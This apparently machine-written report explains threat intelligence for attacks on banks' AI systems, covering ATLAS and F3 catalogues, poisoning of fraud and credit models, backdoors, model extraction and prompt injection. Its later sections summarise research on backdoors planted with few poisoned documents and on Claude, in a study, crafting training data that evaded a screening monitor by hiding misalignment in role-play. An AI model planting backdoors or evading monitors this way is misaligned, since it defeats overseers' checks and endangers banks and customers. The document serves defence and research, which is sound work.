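# Threat intelligence for attacks on AI systems in banks

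## How threat intelligence works and which AI systems banks need to protect

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their likely targets, which an organisation collects and analyses to choose its defences. Banks have used it for years against stolen passwords, malicious software and payment fraud. They now run AI systems that score payments, assess loan applications, answer customers and write code, and people can attack those systems in ways that a conventional threat intelligence programme may not look for. For example, a fraudster can work out which payments a scoring model lets through without breaking into any system or leaving a malicious file for a virus scanner to find.

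*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes threat intelligence as collecting, analysing and sharing information that helps organisations anticipate, detect and respond to attacks. This information includes indicators, which are observable signs of an attack such as a network address or a pattern of queries. It also includes descriptions of attack techniques, which stay the same when the attacker changes addresses or files. Krawczyk and colleagues think conventional threat intelligence provides a solid foundation, but point out that it was not designed with AI in mind.

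### The intelligence cycle and its levels

Analysts usually describe their work as a cycle that starts with a question somebody in the bank needs answered. Suppose the head of fraud asks whether anyone is probing the model that scores payments. To find out, analysts collect the model's logs, runs of small payments that stop just short of a block, reports from other banks, and talk on criminal forums. Much of the analysis that follows is ruling out innocent explanations (a new shopping app that splits its charges can look a lot like probing). The analysts then send each recipient the findings in a usable form, such as a rule for the fraud engine and a paragraph for the head of fraud. Other banks may want a record in STIX, a standard format that machines exchange over a protocol called TAXII. Finally, the fraud team reports what the rule caught and how many honest customers it stopped, and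 analysts use this feedback to revise the next question.

For AI systems, the cycle can fail at the start because nobody asks about a model that the intelligence team does not know exists. Collection is also weaker when a bank does not monitor its own models, because it then has to rely on information from others. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives figures from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Nearly all the firms that answered the full questionnaire had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported each of ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic reviews.

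Intelligence also comes at different levels, depending on who will use it.

- Strategic intelligence serves decisions that take months or years to play out. A board deciding whether to let an AI agent start payments would want to know how often attackers have hijacked such agents elsewhere, and what it cost the owners.
- Operational intelligence concerns a particular campaign or group. An example would be news that a fraud ring is opening accounts with synthetic faces and moves on to another bank every couple of weeks, which gives the banks it has not yet reached a reason to tighten their identity checks.
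- Tactical intelligence is the detail that goes into filters and onto the screens of the staff on shift, such as the device identifiers and recipient accounts that the same ring uses.

(The labels vary. Some authors put bare indicators on a fourth, "technical" level.)

### Why indicators expire and techniques last

Security teams often identify a malicious file by its hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so an attacker can evade a list of known hashes with almost no effort. Network addresses are nearly as easy to replace. A hosting company may also give an abandoned address to a harmless customer, and a bank that still blocks the address will block that customer. Banks close accounts that receive stolen money once they notice them. Sharing indicators like these protects other banks, but the indicators become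 outdated sooner if the attackers find out.

Attackers can change an address or a wording more easily than a technique, because a technique depends on something they do not control. For example, tampering with past transactions can affect any model that learns from them, regardless of who does it or from which address. Likewise, an attacker who hides instructions for a chatbot in a document can use a language model to reword them a thousand times. A list of known wordings is then immediately out of date, but the attacker is still using the same technique. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records them by technique, so its entries stay useful for longer.

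Intelligence about techniques stays useful for longer, but it is harder to apply. A computer can match a hash automatically, while someone has to work out what a technique would look like in the bank's data, and the resulting rule will probably flag some innocent behaviour too. Some indicators also stay useful for a long time. If an attacker uploads a tampered model to a public library, that copy keeps the same hash for as long as people download it.

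### Which AI systems banks run

Nearly every sizeable bank in Europe has AI systems to protect. The European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI and the other 8% are testing or discussing it. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026) puts the share at more than 85% among the large banks under European supervision. For the UK survey, which also covered insurers and investment firms, DIGIT gives 86%, up from 75% in 2024, though the regulators warn that the mix of respondents changed. What an attacker could gain depends on which AI system they target.

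| AI system | What it does in a bank | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud scoring | Rates payments for risk, often in real time | Stolen money passes as normal spending, or a flood of false alarms swamps the investigators |
| Money-laundering screening | Looks for suspicious patterns and helps check new customers' identities | Criminal money moves without a report to the authorities, and false identities get accounts |
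| Credit models | Estimate whether a borrower will repay | Loans that the borrower never means to repay, or knowledge of what to put on an application |
| Customer chatbots | Answer questions, sometimes with access to account data | Other people's data, or a trusted channel for giving customers false instructions |
| Coding assistants | Write and change the bank's software | Flaws in live systems, and any passwords or keys within the assistant's reach |
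| Agents that can act on accounts | Carry out tasks of several steps through the bank's own systems | Payments or changes of address made with the bank's own permissions |

Adoption varies considerably across the systems in the table. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on answers that 352 financial firms gave between October 2025 and January 2026. Including pilots, 75% of the firms used AI for software engineering, 74% for customer support, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk. These figures are only a rough guide to adoption at banks, because more than half of the firms were fintechs, many were small, and all of them chose to take part and reported their own data.

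*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 large banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. According to an ECB annex (2025), the two groups of ten made up about 67% of large banks with AI credit scoring in production and about 26% of those with AI fraud detection in production, respectively. This implies that, of the 110 or so banks in the supervisors' data, roughly 15 used AI for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection. Part of the difference may come from how AI is defined, since Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether European law counts logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, as AI. Applicants may try to fool a credit model whether or not the law classes it as AI.

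Language models have spread through other parts of the bank. Machado lists three main areas: IT work (including coding), legal and document analysis, and front-line uses such as customer support. The EBA found that 55% of the banks it surveyed use general-purpose or agentic AI in processes that involve consumers. That figure includes chatbots, tools that alert customers to suspicious activity, and tools that help call-centre staff.

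AI agents differ widely in how much they can do on their own. Of the 105 UK firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents. DIGIT reports that 46% had agents that execute actions within preset rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Agents that an attacker could trick into moving a customer's money are therefore rare for now. Coding agents are among the most common kinds and seem a more pressing concern, because their code can end up in the bank's other systems. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that AI now produces so much code, so quickly, that manual review is becoming less effective.

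Much of this technology also comes from outside the bank. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey, and 53% of those that firms considered highly material.

### How attackers strike, from training to daily use

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a financial model into three stages: training and updating, deployment (when the model makes its decisions), and operation with monitoring and feedback. The paper stresses that attackers often use legitimate channels, such as making payments or filing applications. A small error can also grow, because one model's output triggers the next automated step and may later be used as training data.

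Data poisoning happens when a model is trained or updated. The attacker alters the training data to make the model behave as they want, for instance by getting fraudulent payments recorded as genuine. Zeng and colleagues also describe attackers adding camouflaged examples to the training data for compliance models. None of the 13 banks that Singh and colleagues studied lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment, so poisoned records at those banks can't affect a deployed model until it is retrained. That gives the bank some time to look for them.

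A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker plants the backdoor during training, or by tampering with the finished model, and uses it after the model is deployed. A credit model with a backdoor could judge ordinary applicants correctly but approve anyone whose form contains a particular combination of values, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal it. Zeng and colleagues identify a vulnerability in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data and a single dishonest participant can plant a backdoor.

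In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something the bank gets from a third party, such as a dataset, a ready-made model, a software library or a hosted service. This can happen before the bank has done any work of its own, and again with every later update. The term refers to the route of attack, which may deliver poisoned data, a backdoor or ordinary malicious code.

In an evasion attack, the attacker doesn't change the model but shapes an input so that the model misjudges it while in use. For example, an attacker might split a theft into payments that resemble the victim's usual shopping.

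Model extraction also targets a model in use. The attacker sends it many queries and trains a copy on the answers. If the copy is good enough, the attacker can use it to test ways to evade the real model without appearing in the bank's logs. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks developed on a substitute model that also work on the real one. A burst of strange queries may therefore be the last sign of an attack that the bank sees before the fraud.

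Prompt injection targets language models while they are in use. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator. A customer might type the instructions into a chat, or they can be in an invoice or email that an agent opens later. Some attackers use invisible characters or look-alike letters to get the instructions past filters.

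### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and AI for defence

People often confuse attacks on a bank's AI, attacks that criminals carry out with AI, and the use of AI to produce threat intelligence. *Financial Services and AI* (2024), from FS-ISAC, the body through which financial firms exchange threat information, separates the three in principle. But it lists "AI poisoning" under the hostile use of AI and "data poisoning" under attacks on AI systems, which suggests that the categories are easy to confuse. The EBA's *Risk assessment report* (2026) describes AI as a "material risk amplifier". That passage is about cyber risk in general, which highly capable language models have made more pressing, and is not evidence that anyone is poisoning credit models.

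A useful test is whether the bank's own AI failed. If criminals use a cloned voice to persuade an employee to send money, they have used AI, but none of the bank's AI has failed. If they use a synthetic face to get past an automated identity check, they have used AI and also evaded the bank's own system. A bank that uses a language model to summarise criminal forums is using AI to produce intelligence, but it is also giving that model text in which criminals could plant instructions.

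### Coverage, precision and lead time

Three measures show how well a bank anticipates attacks. Coverage is the share of real attacks that an intelligence source lists or detects. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real attacks. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the attack it concerns.

When attacks are rare, a detector can have high coverage but low precision. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are evasion attempts. A detector flags 90 of those 100, so its coverage is 90%. It also flags one in every thousand ordinary payments, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 1,090, or roughly 8%, and investigators will spend most of their time on honest customers.

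Coverage is the hardest of these to measure accurately, because it requires a count of all real attacks, including those nobody noticed. Krawczyk and colleagues observe that many attacks on AI go unreported, so calculating coverage from known attacks alone will usually make a source look better than it is.

Lead time is hard to judge mainly because whether it is usable depends on what the bank has to do. Two days' notice may be enough to lower a payment limit or switch off a chatbot, but far too little to retrain a credit model and have it checked before release. Lead time is negative when the warning comes after the attack. It also differs between banks, so a report that arrives too late for the first victim may still give the second a week's notice.

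## What intelligence programmes cover for AI systems

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, gave its ATLAS catalogue the same layout as its older ATT&CK, which catalogues attacks on ordinary computer networks. Many bank security teams already use ATT&CK, so their analysts don't have to learn a new system. Banks can also draw on databases of AI failures, a government framework and a new catalogue of fraud methods. These sources are good at describing what attackers could do but much weaker on what attackers are actually doing to banks, and a bank has to find out some things for itself.

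### How MITRE organises ATLAS

ATLAS (MITRE, 2026) sorts attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some point in the attack, such as getting access to a model or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. For example, model extraction is a sub-technique of getting private information out of a model through its normal query interface. ATLAS also has case studies, as well as countermeasures that MITRE links to the techniques they help against.

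Each case study breaks an attack into steps and links every step to a technique. The first describes how researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, evaded a model that detects malicious network traffic. They found a suitable detection method in a published paper, collected about 60 million samples of traffic and trained a model to stand in for the company's own. They then removed rarely used fields from malicious traffic and kept adjusting it until the model classified it as harmless. A fraudster could follow the same steps against a model that scores payments, but would need payment data, which is harder to get.

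The catalogue has grown quickly. The left-hand column below comes from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and the right-hand column from the July 2026 release. The last two figures in the right-hand column are inferred from the numbering of the entries.

| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
| Countermeasures | 26 | 37 |
| Case studies | 33 | 68 |

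Much of this growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE runs with companies. In May, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project had helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 countermeasures and more than 20 case studies. Sixteen organisations contributed, including five banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. The project also produced scripts for simulating attacks. Cunningham and Dotter do not say which entries came from the banks.

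All 15 techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025 concern language models and the agents built on them, and Cunningham and Dotter also single out those systems as an area of expansion. The new entries matter more for a bank's chatbots and coding assistants than for its fraud scoring and credit models, which are mostly of an older kind that ATLAS labels "predictive AI". A bank should therefore not assume that a bigger catalogue covers its older models any better.

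MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, but the case studies can still be old by the time they appear. Seven of the ten newest case studies in the July 2026 release describe work that was more than ten months old when MITRE created the entry. The other three covered work less than five months old. Anyone who wants early warning would do better to read the researchers' original reports and use ATLAS to classify them.

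### An entry on data poisoning

The entry on training data poisoning dates from 2021, and MITRE last revised it in July 2026. It describes attackers adding, removing or changing records, altering labels (such as whether a past payment was fraudulent or genuine), or interfering with the way an organisation collects feedback. The attacker may want the model to make particular mistakes, perform worse in general, or carry a backdoor. MITRE notes that the effect can last after the poisoned data is gone, so a bank that deletes the bad records still has to retrain the model.

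According to the entry, attackers can get poisoned data into a model by breaking into the training system or tampering with a dataset the victim obtains from someone else. MITRE places the technique under "Persistence", the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system. That fits a backdoor, but a fraud analyst might well look for poisoning under "Impact", where ATLAS puts attacks that damage a system or its results.

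One countermeasure MITRE links to the entry is to put some poisoned records into a realistic copy of the data pipeline and see whether the bank's checks catch them. In another entry, MITRE recommends keeping a full history of each dataset, including its source and every change. MITRE offers less help to analysts looking for signs of a real attack. Its separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks to the files, logs and other digital objects they involve, but the catalogue's *Poison Training Data* page has no such objects yet.

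Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity rating, which users can filter by. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. MITRE rates training data poisoning and model extraction as Realized, but rates working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data as only Feasible. A small team could reasonably start with the Realized techniques.

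However, a single incident anywhere is enough for the top rating. Two ATLAS incidents have "poisoning" in their titles. In 2016, Twitter users sent abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, until it began posting abuse itself. In the other, which ATLAS dates to 2020, someone submitted many altered copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service for sharing malicious files. Neither is much evidence of whether criminals would spend months feeding misleading payments to a bank.

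### What other sources add

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, intended or not. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. The incidents include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition. Contributors can record the attacker's intent and the sector affected, but these fields are optional, and most reports contain only basic details such as a title, a date and the organisation that allegedly deployed the system. An analyst can search the text for a bank's name or for "credit", but can't reliably count attacks on financial AI.

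The AI Vulnerability Database is closer to the lists of software flaws that security teams check every day, but much smaller. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, only two of them from 2025. One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that judges the tone of a text. The model gave biased scores to a neutral sentence depending on which country the sentence mentioned. Users of that model should know about the flaw, but it arose without an attacker. The database concentrates on how developers build models and does not currently cover models in use.

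The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that criminals carry out with AI. NIST took comments on this preliminary version until 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises a workshop NIST held that month. Such a profile sets out what an organisation should be able to do. A bank could use it to look for gaps in its programme, but would still need ATLAS or something similar to know which attacks to prepare for.

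MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework (F3), released in April 2026, covers criminals taking money from banks and their customers, whether or not they attack an AI system. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron argue in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (2026) that signals are hard to connect because fraud analysts see one part of an attack and cyber defenders see another. Positive Technologies' *MITRE Introduces the Fight Fraud Framework* (2026) lists seven tactics in F3, including two that ATT&CK lacks: "Positioning", what the attacker does inside a compromised environment, and "Monetization", turning that access into money. According to Blaze Information Security's *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework*, four of the five banks that worked on ATLAS also worked on F3, as did FS-ISAC.

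A bank would need both catalogues to describe some attacks from start to finish. Suppose a thief works out which payments a scoring model approves, uses stolen cards to buy phones within those limits, and resells them. ATLAS has terms for the probing and evasion, while F3 is better for describing the fraud and resale. If the two teams each record only their own half of the attack, nobody may realise that the thief exploited the model.

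FS-ISAC published six papers in February 2024 that gave the financial sector early guidance on AI. One classifies attacks on AI systems and the controls against them. Others cover using AI for defence, assessing suppliers of generative AI, and setting rules for staff who use outside AI tools. Because the papers are guidance, a bank can't use them to tell how common an attack is. The supplier assessment is probably the easiest to use, since a bank could adapt its questions for the vendor of a fraud model.

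### Setting questions for a card-fraud model

Suppose a bank wants to know what threatens the model that scores its card payments. It can start by listing what the model depends on. The model learns from past payments and their labels. Most fraud labels come from customers who dispute a payment, and investigators add the rest. To score a new payment, the model also uses information about the device and the shop, some of which the bank buys from other companies. A vendor supplied the model, which runs on a cloud service and uses open-source software.

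Next, the bank lists who might attack it. Most will be thieves who want to use stolen cards and make small test payments to see what gets through. Some control accounts in false names. An investigator might take bribes to close fraud cases as genuine payments. Somebody could also break into the vendor's systems, perhaps to reach a different customer.

Putting the two lists together produces questions that the intelligence team can try to answer.

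| Question | Where to look | Likely quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which shops and stolen cards are thieves using now? | Card networks, other FS-ISAC members, criminal markets | Good, but the details soon change |
| How do thieves turn approved payments into cash? | The fraud team's past cases, described with F3 | Good |
| Has anyone tampered with the software the model uses? | Supplier notices, lists of software flaws, ATLAS case studies | Good for flaws that someone has published |
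| Is anyone testing what the model lets through? | The bank's own record of scores and declined payments | Fair, because honest customers also retry payments |
| Did anyone poison the data the vendor trained on? | The vendor | Poor, unless the vendor keeps a history of its data |
| Does anyone have a copy of the model? | Query records at the bank and the vendor | Poor |
| Has anyone tampered with the labels? | Checks inside the bank | Poor |

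Model extraction leaves no trace at the bank except its queries, which may look like ordinary payments from many different cards. If the vendor sells much the same model to several banks, an attacker can study it at one and use what they learn at another. The second bank may then have no queries to find, and would depend on the vendor or the first bank for a warning.

Label tampering is harder for intelligence programmes to cover. A fraud ring can open accounts and spend several months making payments that resemble the fraud it is planning, such as late-night gift card purchases from a new phone. Nobody disputes these payments, because the ring is spending its own money. The bank correctly labels them genuine, and the next version of its model learns that similar payments are safe. The ring has not used a stolen card or broken into anything, so a conventional threat feed has nothing to list.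 Other banks have no reason to report the ring either, unless they are looking for the same pattern. ATLAS describes the technique, but an analyst can't use it to find out whether such a ring exists.

The labels also contain many innocent mistakes. Some customers dispute payments they made, and others never notice a theft. If an investigator is bribed to mark a few fraudulent payments as genuine, those labels won't stand out among them.

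The bank could re-examine a random sample of the payments it has marked as genuine. If the ring made 500 out of a million such payments, a sample of 2,000 would contain one of them on average and would have about a 37% chance of containing none. Even if one turned up, the investigator would probably approve it again, because the account holder really did make the payment.

The odds improve if the bank uses what it knows about fraud rings to narrow the search. Suppose all 500 payments came from accounts that the bank later closed as suspicious, and those accounts made 20,000 payments altogether. A sample of 2,000 from that group would include about 50 of the ring's payments, perhaps enough for someone to spot the gift cards and the new phones. This works only after the bank has closed the ring's accounts, and by then the model may already have learned from the payments. The intelligence team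 also needs help from whoever manages the training data.

### How often attackers use a technique, and against whom

Catalogue entries don't show how common an attack is. For conventional attacks, security companies can estimate this by counting techniques in the malicious files they collect. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) describes one such count by Picus Labs, which found about 15.5 million actions in 1.1 million malicious files and matched them to ATT&CK. It also found that data encryption, a technique typical of ransomware, had declined by 38%. These figures depend on which files the company collected, but a bank can use them to see which techniques are becoming more or less common. A similar count would miss most attacks on a fraud model, because a fraudster needs only a payment, not a malicious file, to evade the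 model, and the bank may well record the loss as ordinary card fraud.

Analysts also have much less information about who the attackers are. ATT&CK has entries on attacker groups and their campaigns, so a bank can look up groups known for attacking banks and see which techniques they use. MITRE updated these entries in October 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). ATLAS has no list of groups. Each of its case studies lists an attacker and a target, but many of the attackers are researchers. Among the first 39 case studies and the ten newest, 38 are exercises and 11 are incidents. ATLAS lists the attacker as unknown in six of those 11 incidents, and in another it lists a group of researchers who had found a company's source code exposed.

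None of these 49 case studies has a bank's fraud or credit model as its named target. However, three of the 11 incidents involve criminals who got past facial recognition or automated identity checks, or who sold tools for doing so. Two concern government services, and the third concerns ProKYC, a tool sold for opening fraudulent accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial services. For a bank that lets customers open accounts with a selfie, this is the most relevant evidence of real attacks in the group.

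The lack of cases about fraud and credit models could mean that attacks on them are rare, or that banks don't recognise the attacks or prefer not to publish them. Counting catalogue entries won't settle the question. Krawczyk and colleagues mention a study of 89 attacks from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, in which a type of model best known for recognising images was among the most attacked, but that may reflect what researchers like to test as much as what criminals attack. Reports from the victims would be better evidence. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes a scheme MITRE has set up for sharing anonymised reports.

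## Experiments on attacks against training data and models

Fraud and credit models may not be hard to attack, even though few attacks on them have been recorded. Researchers have corrupted and evaded similar models in controlled experiments, sometimes by changing a tiny share of the data. But they gave themselves access that a criminal may not have, such as being able to edit training records. A bank reading these results needs to ask who could do the same in its own systems.

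### Changing the data a fraud model learns from

Zeng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data poisoning. Label poisoning changes the answer attached to a record, for instance from "fraud" to "genuine". Feature poisoning keeps the answer but changes the details, such as the amount or time of a payment. Instance poisoning adds new records, which can be real payments the attacker made for this purpose.

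In each case, the attacker wants to choose a few changed records so that the model trained on them fails on chosen cases. Let D be the bank's training data, D′ the altered version, and T the cases the attacker cares about, such as next month's stolen-card payments. The bank trains on D′ and gets a model with settings θ(D′). The attacker's problem is then:

maximise error(θ(D′), T), where θ(D′) minimises error(θ, D′) and D′ differs from D in at most k records.

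A careful attacker would add a condition that the model must still do well on everything outside T.

Finding the best set of labels to flip is very hard to do exactly, because the attacker would have to retrain the model to test each possible set, and there are more than 10^280 ways to pick 200 records out of 2,000. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a label-flipping method that uses shortcuts to find a good set. The attacker still needs the training data, the list of features and the error measure that the model minimises. A data scientist at the bank or its vendor may have all three, but an outside fraudster has none of them.

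Flipping labels at random requires much less knowledge. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a fraud model on a million insurance claims, then flipped 5% of the labels and trained it again. The share of fraudulent claims it caught fell from 88% to 47%, and its precision fell from 79% to 38%.

The paper gives the poisoned model's accuracy as 74.5%, but its other figures for the same model imply about 95%. It is also unclear whether the attack changed 5% of the fraud labels alone or 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, because the paper describes it both ways. If 2% of the claims were fraudulent, the first version would change 1,000 records. The second would also label 49,000 honest claims as fraud, more than tripling the fraud total, which an insurer would surely notice.

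*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar weakness in spam filters, which get significantly worse at detecting spam after an attacker relabels a small fraction of it as legitimate. An attacker can do more harm by carefully choosing which records to change. Zeng and colleagues describe a trading experiment in which researchers sorted the training examples by profit and swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the least profitable. Changing 10% of the examples raised losses by more than 130%.

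Ten per cent would be a lot of records to change at a bank, but an attacker may need far fewer because fraud is so rare. If a bank trains a model on 1,000,000 transactions, of which 2,000 are fraud, an attacker could remove a tenth of the fraud examples by relabelling 200 of them as normal. That would change only 0.02% of all the labels.

If the attacker picks the 200 at random, the training data still contains plenty of examples of every kind of fraud, so the model may hardly change. The attacker would do better to relabel every example of one scheme, such as refunds sent to newly opened prepaid cards. The table shows possible results if the poisoned model then misses every case of that scheme in a test on another million payments with the same mix of fraud.

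| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Genuine payments wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.86% | 99.84% |
| Share of fraud caught | 80% | 70% |
| Share of fraud caught, if the attacker relabelled the same scheme in the test data | 78% | 78% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, and it would be 99.8% even for a model that never flagged anything. The share of fraud caught is a better measure, but it can also be misleading if the test labels come from the same tampered source. Both models would then appear to catch 1,400 of 1,800 frauds, and the bank would miss a real drop of ten percentage points.

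A bribed investigator could probably relabel 200 frauds in a year, since that is less than one per working day. But a customer who disputed a payment will complain if they don't get the money back, so the investigator might have to refund them and record the payment as a shop's billing error.

Instance poisoning does not require an insider. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker added a few misleading examples each time the model was updated. The error rate was zero after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth and 0.73% after the tenth, but 30% after the fifteenth. A bank that compared each new model only with the previous one could miss the early stages, and would do better to keep an older model for comparison as well. The attacker would also need patience, because if a bank retrains its model every quarter, the fifteenth round comes three and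 a half years after the first.

Backdoors in face recognition could be quicker to exploit. In another experiment that Zeng and colleagues cover, a researcher added a small mark to a few training photographs and labelled them all as the same person. The model then identified almost any face with the mark as that person, while its accuracy on ordinary faces hardly changed. The attacker needs to be able to alter the training photographs, so a bank that buys its selfie check would have to rely on the vendor to protect them.

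The evidence on feature poisoning in finance is thinner. In Zeng and colleagues' main example, the attacker alters the recent values fed into a known model that forecasts natural-gas prices. This seems closer to evasion than to poisoning, since the model itself doesn't change.

Label tampering leaves a trace if the bank stores who changed each label and when. The fraud investigators' managers could be the first to see it. Poisoning through real payments alters no records, and the first person who could notice it is whoever reviews the accounts that made the payments.

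### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, much of it from the public web. A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute undermined researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model. Under that assumption, poisoning a large model would require planting a very large amount of text.

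For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The larger models read proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until it met the trigger, and then to produce gibberish.

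The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

A bank is unlikely to train a large language model from scratch, but it may well fine-tune one by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, teaching a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

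However, the attacker in the fine-tuning experiment wrote both the request and the answer. A customer who wants to poison a bank's chatbot can write only the requests, because the answers come from the bank's staff or its existing chatbot. A contractor who prepares training examples can write both. Souly and colleagues note that such contractors could be infiltrated, but say the feasibility of this route is less well studied.

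The backdoors were also simple. Besides gibberish, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor, planted during pretraining, that switches the model's output from English to German. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it, but did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was much smaller than frontier models. These findings therefore do not show that 250 web pages are enough to make a bank's coding assistant leak passwords.

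There is little reason to think that size will protect larger models from poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than the smaller ones. These findings don't quantify the effect of poisoning on fraud scoring, where the models and data are very different.

### Poisoned data that passes inspection

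Screening training data before use is the obvious defence, but it can miss texts that make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested two automatic screens on several sets of text. They flagged 97.3% and 99.0% of a sample of risky financial advice, but at most 2.25% of texts containing false statements about ordinary facts, even though training on some of those texts made a model misaligned. The screens missed most of these texts because they checked for harmful content, and the texts contained hardly any.

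An attacker who can test training data against the monitor that screens it has a further advantage. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for training examples that would pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could test its attempts against that monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The monitor resembled one that Anthropic uses in production as one of several defences. An outside attacker would not normally have a copy to test against.

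A bank might instead test a suspicious batch by training a trial model on it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can miss poisoned data. The researchers told a model to answer in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

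Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a series of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express the strength of the resulting backdoor, L, on a scale from 0 to 1:

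L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly the model is biased against attributing the behavior in the poisoned examples to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

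The researchers also tested a small image classifier, which is closer to a fraud model because both sort inputs into categories. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then made the classifier label new pictures of those digits as 7, whether or not the researchers added clean data. On other digits, which they had never poisoned, the patch produced a 7 9.8% of the time. That rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4.

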